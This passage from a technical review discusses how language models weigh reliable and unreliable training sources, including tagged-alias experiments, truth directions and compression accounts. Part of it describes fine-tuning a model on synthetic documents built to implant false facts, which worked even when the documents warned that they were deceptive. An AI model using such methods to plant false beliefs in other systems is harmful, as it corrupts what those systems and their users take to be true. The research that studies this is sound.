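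This result agrees with the argument that a late label can't affect how a left-to-right model processes the words before it. However, the method makes the result almost inevitable. If the name comes last, the activity at every earlier token is the same whichever name follows, so averaging over the whole biography dilutes any difference the model represents. Comparing preference scores for the two positions, or looking at the activity on the names alone, would have been a fairer test.

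### Why a rising curve fits both accounts

The results of all three experiments match the latent-source account's predictions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites the TechNews result, alongside IML, as a case where the model infers a source's reliability from what its statements imply.

The gradient-alignment account predicts the same rise, as the earlier calculation with the variance penalty showed. It is also consistent with the odd result at $\alpha=0.95$. If the tag switches on a connection from definitions to answers, it does so for every definition with that tag, including the 5% that are false.

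The exact shape of the curve does little to distinguish the two accounts. A steady increase in trust can look like a sudden jump if the experimenters record only the model's preferred answer, and noise can make a jump look gradual. Without the underlying probabilities, nearly any rising curve fits either account.

A better test would repeat the whole sweep at two batch sizes, using plain SGD and models matched for accuracy on aliases without definitions. If the optimizer's bias produces the effect, the gap between the tags should grow more slowly with $\alpha$ when batches are large. If the model infers reliability from the data, both batch sizes should give the same curve, because the data are the same.

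### A tag with no track record

The unseen tag in the two-stage experiment is an exception to this pattern. On entity attribution, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one, but not when it trained on all the data together.

This is mainly a problem for the latent-source account, since no Beta prior allows it, while the gradient-alignment account doesn't predict how a new tag should rank. Selective retrieval also has trouble explaining it. If the model has learned to look where it stores reliable-tag definitions, definitions with an unfamiliar tag should be stored elsewhere, or at best in the same place, so they should be no easier to find than the reliable-tag ones.

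The difference between the two ways of training suggests that familiarity may be involved. By the start of Stage 2, the reliable tag has appeared before 1,000 different names, 20 times each. Those associations might interfere with a new definition when the model has to produce a name. The unreliable tag would face the same interference, so the gap between the two familiar tags would remain, while the new tag would have an advantage unrelated to trust. In joint training, all the tags start equally unfamiliar, so this advantage should disappear, and it did.

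Training losses were essentially the same for all the definitions in Stage 2, so the old associations did not noticeably stop the model from fitting the new ones. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the old associations could still interfere when a question is worded differently from the definition.

A simple control would be to include the third tag in Stage 1, on 1,000 definitions of aliases that never appear in any QA pair, so that the tag is familiar but still has no track record. If the reliable tag then overtook it, familiarity would explain the anomaly, and the latent-source account would be much more plausible. If the third tag stayed ahead, it would be hard to argue that the model's trust in a source controls how much it learns.

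### When credible names made no difference

If models learn more from sources that look reliable, then making a document look more credible should make a model more likely to believe it. As mentioned at the start, *Believe It or Not* found no strong effect of this kind. The researchers had Claude make four revised versions of a finished set of documents that asserted a made-up fact, changing as little else as possible:

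| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the made-up fact |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions replace the invented ones | No clear difference |
| Believable invented people and institutions appear throughout | No clear difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No clear difference |
| Lay terms replace technical language | Lower on some tests |

The drop with lay language was clearest in a test that asked the model which of two detailed accounts, one true and one false, was more likely. Both accounts were highly technical, so the drop may only mean that documents in lay terms prepared the model less well for that test. The result is consistent with Llama 2's preference for formal styles, and is equally weak evidence about trust.

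The latent-source account is consistent with names and institutions having no effect. The standard set had 40,000 documents, all stating the same fact. If 1,000 independent sources agree on a yes-or-no question and each has only a 51% chance of being right, the odds in favour of their answer are already more than $10^{17}$ to 1. At those odds, more reliable sources make no visible difference. The 40,000 documents weren't independent, but a model that treated them as independent would reach the same conclusion.

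Work on sources in the prompt suggests that models do give repetition this kind of weight. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting documents. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed this preference.

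Models may also be poor judges of which sources deserve trust. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), a reliable source in the prompt changes models' answers barely more than an unreliable one does, and models respond slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. When the models rated the sources first, their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with actual reliability. If models judge credibility this inaccurately, replacing an invented professor with a real one might not change their judgment in the intended direction. These results are about prompts, though, and models may not treat training documents the same way.

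The gradient-alignment account explains the results more easily. Changing a few names leaves most of a document's tokens the same, so the gradient and its alignment with questions about the fact hardly change. Stating the fact more directly should matter more, because the statement then has more in common with the questions, and the researchers did find that directness helped.

The set-up would also hide a modest effect under either account. It had no Stage 1, and each model trained on only one version of the documents, so the credible and less credible versions never competed the way the newspapers and novels did for Llama 2.

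Belief was also close to its ceiling for the more plausible facts, where 10,000 documents already produced high scores on direct questions. The ablations would be more informative if they used a few thousand documents, when belief is only starting to form, and if the two versions asserted different facts in the same training run.

Another experiment in *Believe It or Not* is harder for the latent-source account to explain. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false claims. When asked directly, models could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on the documents still implanted the false claims, and the notices weakened belief only in the most outlandish ones.

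The large number of documents could explain the null result for credible names, but it can't explain this result. If a source announces that it is trying to deceive, further statements from it should not make its claims more believable. The notice also came first, so it could have affected how the model processed everything after it. At least in Llama 3.3 70B, the ability to recognize that a document is false evidently did little to control what the model learned from it.

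The account could still be right about cues whose reliability the model has learned in training, since the notices had no track record either. One could test this by first training the model on many documents with such notices, along with other text that contradicts those documents' claims, and then repeating the experiment with new facts.

Some framing did prevent the model from adopting the false belief. In a third variation, the researchers trained the model on chats instead of documents. In the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), they told the model that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer held the belief. They suggest that the training updates affected something like a capacity for role-play and not the model's ordinary answers. The text before a statement can therefore greatly affect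 what a model learns from it, but an instruction to pretend was much more effective at preventing the belief than a warning that the statement was false.

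## Small models trained from scratch with labelled sources

During pretraining, Llama 3.3 70B had already learned the normal use of warnings and of instructions to pretend, so it is hard to tell how much of its response came from the experiment. A network trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of the word "define" or the name of a newspaper, and the experimenters choose all its training data. If it learns more from one source than from another, the cause must be in those data and the training process.

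### Aliases for numbers

Krasheninnikov and colleagues rebuilt the two-stage experiment with whole numbers from 0 to 99 in place of famous people. Each of 8,000 aliases stands for one number, and a definition looks like "[tag] xyz 42". A question gives an alias and a list of eight numbers, and the network must say whether the alias's number is in the list. Half the correct answers are "Yes", so guessing scores 50%.

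Stage 1 covers 3,200 aliases defined with the reliable tag and 3,200 defined with the unreliable tag, and each alias has 12 QA pairs. Stage 2 adds definitions of 800 new aliases per tag. The network has the architecture of Pythia-70M, the smallest model size in the experiment, but starts from random parameters. Every tag, alias and number is a single token.

After Stage 2, the network answered questions about new aliases slightly better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, and the difference was statistically very clear over 50 seeds. Because the network was trained from scratch, Stage 1 can't have worked by connecting the tags to a distinction between credible and doubtful text learned in pretraining.

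The effect also depended on the number of questions per alias. With more than 12, accuracy on held-out questions reached 99%, but the definitions no longer made a difference in either stage.

If the other numbers in a list are random, a wrong number appears in a "Yes" list with probability 7/99. After three "Yes" answers, the expected number of wrong candidates left is $99\times(7/99)^3\approx0.035$. The six "Yes" answers therefore almost certainly identify the number, and a perfect reasoner would not need the definition. The network presumably benefits from definitions only because it is bad at working out the number from the lists. More questions presumably remove that weakness, so definitions stop helping.

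This result fits poorly with the idea that the network judges how reliable its sources are. Additional questions make each tag's track record clearer, so an ideal reasoner would believe new reliable-tag definitions at least as firmly as before, but the network made no use of them. Its use of new definitions seems to depend on whether using definitions lowered the loss in Stage 1, not on how much evidence Stage 1 contained about which tag was right. Selective retrieval fits this well, since training would not teach the network to look up definitions if doing so didn't lower the loss. The gradient-alignment account also fits, because a network that already answers correctly has small gradients on its answers, which leaves little for SGD's bias to align.

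The experiment had no third, unfamiliar tag. Adding one would be a way to investigate the new tag's strange lead in Pythia-2.8B, and one seed takes only about three GPU-hours.

### Aliases for grids of digits

The second task uses images. An alias is a 3 × 3 grid of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and it stands for a grid of nine labels, such as A and B. A definition shows the digits with a tag, which is a row of small black and white squares along the top, and the network has to output all nine labels. A question shows the same digits without the tag and with a border around one of them, and the network has to output the label for that position.

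For each alias, the training questions leave out one of the nine positions. The network can reliably answer questions about that position only if it has learned the label from the definition. Each training example also uses newly sampled pictures of the digits, so memorizing particular pixels doesn't help.

The researchers trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on all the data in a single stage. It is a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, which processes an image by applying the same small filters across it. With at least 50 pairs of aliases and label grids, the model did much better on questions about definition-only aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one. The gap grew with the number of pairs.

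An ideal reasoner would not need hundreds of definitions to learn that a tag is reliable. After ten that fit the answers, it would already assign a probability of 11/12 to the next one fitting too. The effect's continued growth is easier to explain by the difficulty of memorizing. The network can learn a few aliases separately, including the false definitions, but when there are hundreds, a general rule that depends on the tag becomes an easier way to fit the data.

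This network has no attention heads, doesn't predict the next word and was never trained on language, so IML can't require any of those things. This fits the gradient-alignment account, which relies only on features that nearly all neural networks share. But it doesn't show that SGD's bias causes IML, and this network was trained with AdamW, which has a different bias.

The result rules out the more human-sounding versions of the latent-source account. A network that labels digits presumably has no concept of honesty, and it can't have learned that the pattern means "is not" by linking it to a word. But it can still have an internal feature that responds to the pattern and changes how it processes the rest of the image. The pattern is always visible when the network predicts the labels, just as the tag in "[tag] bgn Darwin" precedes the name. So the network may still fit a weaker version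 of the account, in which it learns something about each source and this controls what it stores.

The image result is less informative than the number result because the image experiment had only one training stage, so it can't show that a difference existed before training on the new definitions began.

### Labels for text worth storing

In another set of experiments, a source label helped models store facts even though all the sources were equally truthful. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. When trained only on these biographies, a GPT-2 model stored about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and about two after 1,000.

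They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million. The pool was so large that most people in it never appeared and hardly any appeared twice. The remaining eighth covered a much smaller group, whose facts were repeated as often as before.

| Rest of the training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
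|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | As low as 1/20 |
| Junk | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Junk | 600 | About 2/3 |
| Junk | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Junk, with a special token on useful biographies | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Junk, with a special token on useful biographies | 300 | Same |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | Same |

Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The models were trained without any explanation of the token, but it improved their capacity about tenfold at 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of Wikipedia's text, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains to prioritize.

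The comparison with Wikipedia can mislead, because the junk was not false. Both groups had randomly generated attributes, and no document contradicted another. What made some biographies useful was that their facts came up again. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also distinguish this result, where usefulness means frequency, from their own, where it means consistency with other data.

The training loss also directly rewards favouring useful biographies over junk ones, because learning a useful biography helps the model predict the next one about the same person, while learning a junk biography almost never helps. In Stage 2 of the IML experiment, the loss doesn't reward favouring either tag in this way. A closer test would train one of these models on new people, half with the special token and half without, repeat both groups equally often, and compare how quickly the model learned them.

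Interference may explain the token's effect better than priority does. In the one-layer example of how an update spreads, a training step on one document changes the output on another in proportion to the overlap between their internal vectors. Useful and junk biographies look alike, so steps on junk would keep disturbing the facts the model had stored from the useful ones. A token that made the two groups' vectors less similar would protect those facts. Interference would also explain why highly repetitive text does no harm, since the model soon fits it and its gradients shrink. Allen-Zhu and Li add that marking the junk instead also works, which suggests that the label only has to distinguish the two groups.

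Later work suggests that the tenfold improvement may not be typical. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed similar biographies with real web text and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When biographies made up a small share of the text, training longer barely helped, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the share shrank. Near the threshold where models start to learn the biographies, a label that made learning only moderately easier could greatly change what a model stores.

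A one-bit label may also matter less in real pretraining. Fan and colleagues found that putting a coarse quality score at the start of web pages did not speed up training, and that combining two helpful kinds of label worked no better than using one. Perhaps a coarse label adds little because the quality of a real page is usually obvious from its text. In the synthetic data, only the name distinguishes a useful biography from junk.

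### Labels for hidden grammars

Higuchi and colleagues asked when labels help a model identify a property of the text that it can't observe directly. Their texts are strings of symbols produced by artificial grammars. Each string begins as one symbol, and in each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each round has two possible sets of rules, so there are $2^5=32$ possible grammars.

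A full label consists of five tokens, one for each choice of rules. The researchers trained 12-layer Transformers with the first one, the first three or all five label tokens at the start of half the texts, and blank placeholders at the start of the rest. They compared these with a model trained without labels. The loss covered only the text, so the models were not trained to predict the labels.

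When labels were available at test time, they made the text much easier to predict. When they were absent, training with labels made no difference to the average loss. But the models differed when the researchers gave them the beginning of a string and checked whether they completed it grammatically:

| Label tokens in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
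|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five symbols, models trained with three or five label tokens almost always failed. Given 25 or more, one or three label tokens helped a little, while all five gave no clear benefit. Linear probes showed a similar pattern. At the start of a text, they recovered the grammar barely better than chance from models trained with three or five label tokens, but much better from the model trained without labels. Most of this gap disappeared once the models had processed 50 to 100 symbols.

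Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the formula for averaging over a hidden variable. A model trained without labels has to infer the grammar from the text alone, while a model trained with labels can learn separately how to infer the label and how to continue the text given the label. The model trained with labels becomes good at continuing the text given the label but worse at inferring the label, so it does well only when the prompt makes the label easy to infer.

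The collapse at short prompts is probably less dramatic than it looks in the table. A complete string has about 100 symbols on average, so a model that almost never finishes one correctly would have to give impossible symbols about 5% of the probability at each step, which would raise its loss by about 0.05. The reported losses differ by no more than about 0.0005 at any position. The two results are compatible if the models always continued with the most probable symbol, since that can lead them into strings that are rare in the test data. The probes are therefore better evidence than this collapse that labels weakened the models' inference.

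Questions in the IML experiment resemble the short prompts, since only the alias hints at the tag. Training with the tag always in the context does little to teach a model to infer it from such clues, which would fit the tag probes' failure on definitions in the standard order.

However, a model can't infer a source's reliability from a definition, whereas it can infer a grammar from a long enough text. The grammar experiments show that Transformers can infer a hidden variable within one text. They didn't test whether a label changes how much a model learns from a later training step, which the latent-source account requires.

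### Mathematical models of combining facts

Researchers can derive what training will do in a simple enough network. No published derivation seems to cover IML itself, but several from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a network could come to represent truth. Each of their texts contains two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices that the first fact is false can stop expecting the second to be true. With many possible answers, noticing this saves

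$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the second answer. The saving is one bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A one-layer Transformer can track whether a text is true by comparing the first answer with the one it has stored. If they match, parts of its internal vector cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which strengthens the remaining signal and makes the next prediction more confident. This partly supports the latent-source account, because it shows that ordinary training can reward a network for tracking truth. But here the reward comes from predicting the rest of the same text, whereas in the IML experiment, definitions and questions are separate documents.

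Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, study facts in separate documents. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. Will it conclude that Raul speaks French? They consider a one-layer network with a table of scores, one for each pairing of a person with an answer:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
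| French | 1 | $t$ |

Training fixes every entry but $t$. If the network stores the table as one matrix $W$, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. This gives $t=0$, so the model can't predict what Raul speaks. Transformers normally store such a table as a product of two matrices, $W=OV^\top$. Gradient descent then favours a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For this table, the nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $t=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $t=1$, so the model predicts that Raul speaks French.

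In the product form, Raul, Paris and French each have a vector, and training on Alice makes the vectors for Paris and French similar. A gradient step on "Raul lives in Paris" therefore moves Raul's vector towards the vectors for both Paris and French. In the single matrix, the same step leaves the entry for Raul and French unchanged.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right answer beats every wrong one by a margin of at least

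$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\,1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ people per city come with both facts, $m_{\text{test}}$ come with only one, and the margin on the training facts is at least 1. One complete example for every three incomplete ones guarantees a margin of 0.58. In an experiment with this ratio, the product form answered the missing questions and the single matrix failed, though both fitted the training data perfectly.

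The theorem matters for IML because it holds even for infinitely small steps on the full training set, where there is no variance penalty. Even then, a step on one fact helps with another. Gradients of related documents can therefore become aligned because of how the network multiplies its parameters together, without the small-batch bias that the gradient-alignment account relies on.

The same mechanism links facts that have no real connection. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with seven to nine billion parameters on facts about invented people, pairing some people's cities with the matching languages and scrambling the pairs for others. They ranked ten possible answers from 0 (most probable) to 9. Llama-3-8B gave the expected answer an average rank of 0.00 for matching pairs and 1.18 for scrambled ones. A model that ranked the five languages above the other answers,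 but in random order, would average 2. Mistral-7B-v0.3 averaged 2.10 and Qwen-2-7B 4.55 on scrambled pairs, so not every model learned false links easily, and agreement with what a model has already learned evidently matters too.

The order of training can also determine whether a model combines facts. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, consider a model that learns that animals A and B both have feathers and that B is a bird. They prove that a simplified Transformer will predict that A is also a bird if it first learns that both have feathers. If it learns that B has feathers only after learning the other two facts, it fits all three but doesn't predict that A is a bird.

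Learning the similarity first gives the two animals nearly identical internal vectors, so whatever the model later learns about one applies to the other. Similarly, Stage 1 of IML could prepare representations that determine how far a Stage 2 definition spreads. This proof also uses full-batch gradient descent with small steps. It relies on freezing the layers that create the shared vectors before training on the later facts, which protects the similarity more than ordinary fine-tuning would. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agreed qualitatively with the theory.

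None of these derivations includes sources with different track records. *Out-of-Context Abduction* treats reliability as a hypothesis that a model infers, but it does not describe training dynamics from which one could derive the inference.

### The smallest model that could separate the accounts

Only the number and image tasks include both sources that differ in accuracy and new definitions that don't help the model answer any training question. Neither experiment varied the batch size or added an explicit penalty, so neither distinguishes between the gradient-alignment and latent-source accounts.

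If the attention in Huang and colleagues' network stayed fixed, adding a tag would not be enough. The network would sum a separate contribution from each token, so the tag could shift the overall prediction but could not control how much of a training step went into the alias. To control that, the tag would have to multiply another term in the network.

A small extension of the number task would do. Give each alias $a$ two vectors, $u_a$ and $v_a$, and each number a vector of its own. The model answers a question by comparing $u_a$ with the vectors of the numbers in the list. It predicts the number in a definition with tag $t$ from the mixture

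$$h=g_t\,u_a+(1-g_t)\,v_a,$$

where the gate $g_t$ is a value between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each tag. An open gate stores the definition where questions can reach it, and a closed gate stores it where they can't.

Let $G$ be the gradient of the definition's loss with respect to $h$. One SGD step on the two alias vectors changes $u_a$ by $-\eta g_t G$ and $h$ by $-\eta\,[g_t^2+(1-g_t)^2]\,G$. Suppose Stage 1 has left the gate $g_t$ at 0.8 for the reliable tag and 0.2 for the unreliable tag. The bracketed factor is 0.68 for both tags, so for the same $G$ the model fits both definitions equally fast. But $u_a$ moves four times as far after the reliable tag, so the model's answers differ even though its training losses are equal, as in the original experiment.

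In Stage 1, the definition's loss pushes $g_t$ in the direction of $-G\cdot(u_a-v_a)$, which opens the gate when $u_a$ predicts the number better than $v_a$ does. Training on questions makes $u_a$ fit the answers, so the gate should open for the reliable tag, where the definition agrees with the answers, and close for the unreliable tag, where it doesn't. The ordinary loss could therefore separate the gates and produce IML at any batch size.

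The ordinary loss and SGD's variance penalty both move the gates, and in a model this small an experimenter could calculate their effects separately at every step. Summing each effect over Stage 1 would show which one separated the gates. If the ordinary loss caused nearly all of the separation, and full-batch training with very small steps gave the same result, IML would not require the optimizer's bias. If the gates separated only after the experimenter added noise or an explicit penalty, the gradient-alignment account would be right about this model.

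The design builds in the gates, so it can test why they separate but not whether real networks have them. It also ties each gate to one tag, and responding to a particular string is a very limited way to represent reliability. Testing for a richer representation requires an ordinary Transformer and the renaming test, in which a source continues under a new tag.

That Transformer could still be tiny. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained two-layer networks with 4,051 parameters, and their predictions followed the evidence for a hidden cause within a sequence. A version for IML would need more parameters, mainly to store the aliases, but full-batch training and complete gradient measurements would still be feasible.

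The experiment should also include aliases that never appear in training, to check for a simpler process. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning often produces surprising generalization by adding essentially the same vector to a model's activity on every input. A constant shift can't by itself explain why bgn and qwe end up with different answers, since questions about either would receive the same shift. But it could raise or lower accuracy on all aliases at once, and accuracy on the untrained aliases would show how much of any improvement came from that.

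## Small models trained on unlabelled mixtures of true and false text

In the number and image tasks, a tag always showed the network which source it was learning from, but most real text has no such tag. To track trustworthiness in untagged text, a model would have to infer it from which statements agree with one another, and the largest set of agreeing statements might not be the true one.

Transformers can make this kind of inference when all the evidence is in one text. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on unlabelled sequences from randomly generated sources. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, which is given how the sources are generated but not which source produced the sequence. In the simplest case, each source was a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. This is the ideal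 reasoner's problem with "heads" in place of "true", so the best prediction is again $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A two-layer transformer matched it at every bias they tested. When the sequences came from three different families of source, four-layer models were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal prediction after four tokens.

None of these sources produces true or false statements, and the model's weights stay fixed while it makes the inference. But the result makes it plausible that a model could infer a source's reliability without a label, if doing so helped it predict the training text.

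### Truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn about truth by grouping sources. Writers who tend to be right may share other features, such as a formal style. A model could learn this shared "persona", infer it from the start of a text and continue the text to match it.

One study tested the idea by training a four-layer Transformer from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each training text names an agent and gives an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has two meanings, one designated true and the other false. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful agent usually answers 5 and an untruthful one usually answers 1. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.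 Nothing in the training data states which agents belong to the same group.

In the most informative test, four of the seven agents never used the fourth operator in training. One of them, G, was truthful on the other three operators, and another, D, was untruthful on all three. The other three agents used all four operators. When those three were each either always truthful or always untruthful, the model answered truthfully for G and untruthfully for D on the fourth operator. When each was truthful on a different pair of operators, this pattern disappeared. The model even answered untruthfully for G, because the agent most similar to G was untruthful on the fourth operator.

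The model had therefore formed a hidden variable for a group of sources and could use it in a new case. But truth has no special role in this variable. The two meanings of each operator were about equally hard to learn, so the variable could equally be described as recording which of two groups an agent belongs to. D's consistent errors generalized in the same way as G's correct answers.

Joshi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activity just before it gave an answer. The probes recovered the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%, whichever kind of agent the text named. Control probes, trained to recover the answer to an unrelated operation, reached at most 48%. The model apparently computes both answers and then picks one, which resembles selective retrieval.

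There is some evidence of a shared persona in a real language model too. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. This raised the share of truthful answers to questions about unrelated facts from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers reduced it to 10%. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions rest on a false assumption.

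### A truth direction in one layer

Ravfogel and colleagues removed even the agents' names. Each of their texts has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", which give two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Both attributes are right with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random. The only clue to whether the second attribute will be right is whether the first one was.

In the simplest version, the network has one attention layer that averages over the tokens so far. After training, a subject $x$ and attribute $y$ together contribute four terms to the network's internal vector, before averaging. Each term has a positive coefficient. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity, the contribution is approximately

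$$\left(e_{s(y)}-e_x\right)+\left(u_{a(x)}-u_y\right).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, and $s(y)$ is the subject that $y$ correctly describes. The $e$ vectors represent tokens as inputs, the $u$ vectors represent them as outputs, and all these vectors are orthogonal to one another.

"France, Paris" contributes nothing, because the terms cancel in pairs. "France, Rome" leaves four terms, one each for France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and their sum has a squared length of 4. A linear probe can detect this difference once the network has rescaled its vector to a fixed length. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the rescaling, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute.

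A network with all its parameters trained on data that was 99% true memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. Until then, the network predicted the right attribute even when the first fact was false. This order makes sense, since the network can't classify "France, Rome" as false before it has stored "France, Paris". The direction emerged later when 99.9% of the texts were true, and did not emerge when all of them were.

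Small transformers trained on simple natural-language facts went through the same two phases. The phases were more gradual in saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, where the truth signal was already growing while the model was still memorizing. There was no sign that rescaling created the signal in Pythia, so a truth direction may arise differently in large models than in the toy network.

Llama-3-8B responds to false context as the theory predicts. When a statement about the language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable than when it followed two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the model's activations tended to make the correct answer more probable again.

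However, these experiments used only one type of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that large models have truth directions, some more general than others. Steering along a direction specific to one domain increased a model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the most general direction slightly worsened its performance. A model can therefore represent truth in general without using that representation to answer questions.

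The reward for tracking truth is also probably much weaker in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues support their assumption with news articles in which annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. Finding one false mention in an article therefore raises the probability that another is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, whereas in the toy data the probability rises to 100%. The labels record whether an event happened, so a correct report that a planned strike did not take place would count as false.

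The false attributes in these experiments are random or nearly so, so the experiments don't cover a source that is consistently wrong. Suppose each subject instead had one fixed false attribute, so that false texts always gave Rome for France and Osaka for Japan. Using the first fact to predict the second attribute would then reduce the loss on that attribute from $H_2(\rho)$ bits to zero, the same reduction as with random errors and many possible attributes. Training would favour tracking the hidden variable just as strongly, but after "France, Rome" the network would confidently predict "Osaka" for Japan instead of becoming unsure. If half the texts were false, the data would not show which set of answers was true.

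### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested both kinds of error. The main training set has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one, and neither is labelled.

In one condition the errors are random, so a step that should give $2x+15$ might give $2x+11$. In the other, the errors follow a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$. The models resemble GPT-2, have 3.5 million to 86 million parameters and start from random weights.

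The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. This exaggerates any preference for truth when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are wrong, and that a wrong solution can take any of ten equally likely forms. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison even though the model doesn't favour truth.

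Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every error that the program generating the data could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)} .$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the data scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The table gives averages over four seeds. The last column uses only problems whose correct and incorrect solutions have the same length, because shorter solutions tend to be more probable.

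| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

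On the corrected measure, only the largest model favoured the truth over random errors, scoring 9 points above the 50% baseline. On the pairwise test, it scored 37 points above the baseline, and the smaller models also strongly favoured the truth.

Small models spread some probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training. This could hide a small preference for truth, so their low scores don't show that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no errors, the 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%. On a second training set, where each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution but not both, the preference for truth appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% in the largest.

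No model in the table favoured the truth when the false text followed a consistent rule. Neither did models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs in which, for example, "Japan" replaced every "France". They ranked the original paragraph above the altered one about half the time or slightly less.

Models could also come to prefer consistent errors when these outnumbered correct solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. With random errors, the largest model kept some preference for truth even when there were four wrong solutions for every correct one. The correct solution's share was 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

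*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes a similar limit for models trained on the work of fallible experts. Choosing the most probable answer removes the experts' errors only if they are uncorrelated. The right answer is still the most common one when a hundred people each make their own mistakes, but not when they share a misconception.

### Two failed tests of compression

Krestnikov started from the idea that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Lowering a model's loss is equivalent to encoding its training data in fewer bits. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, whereas each random error has to be stored separately. A consistent false rule is about as compact as the true one, so compression would not favour either. The idea fits the main contrast, but two more specific tests did not support it.

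The first experiment gave each type of problem several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. This makes the errors harder to encode, so the preference for truth should grow with the number of rules. The correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. But its share of the total probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The success rate rose only because the probability of false solutions was split among more rules. The first version of the paper used this experiment as its main evidence, and Krestnikov now reports it as a negative control.

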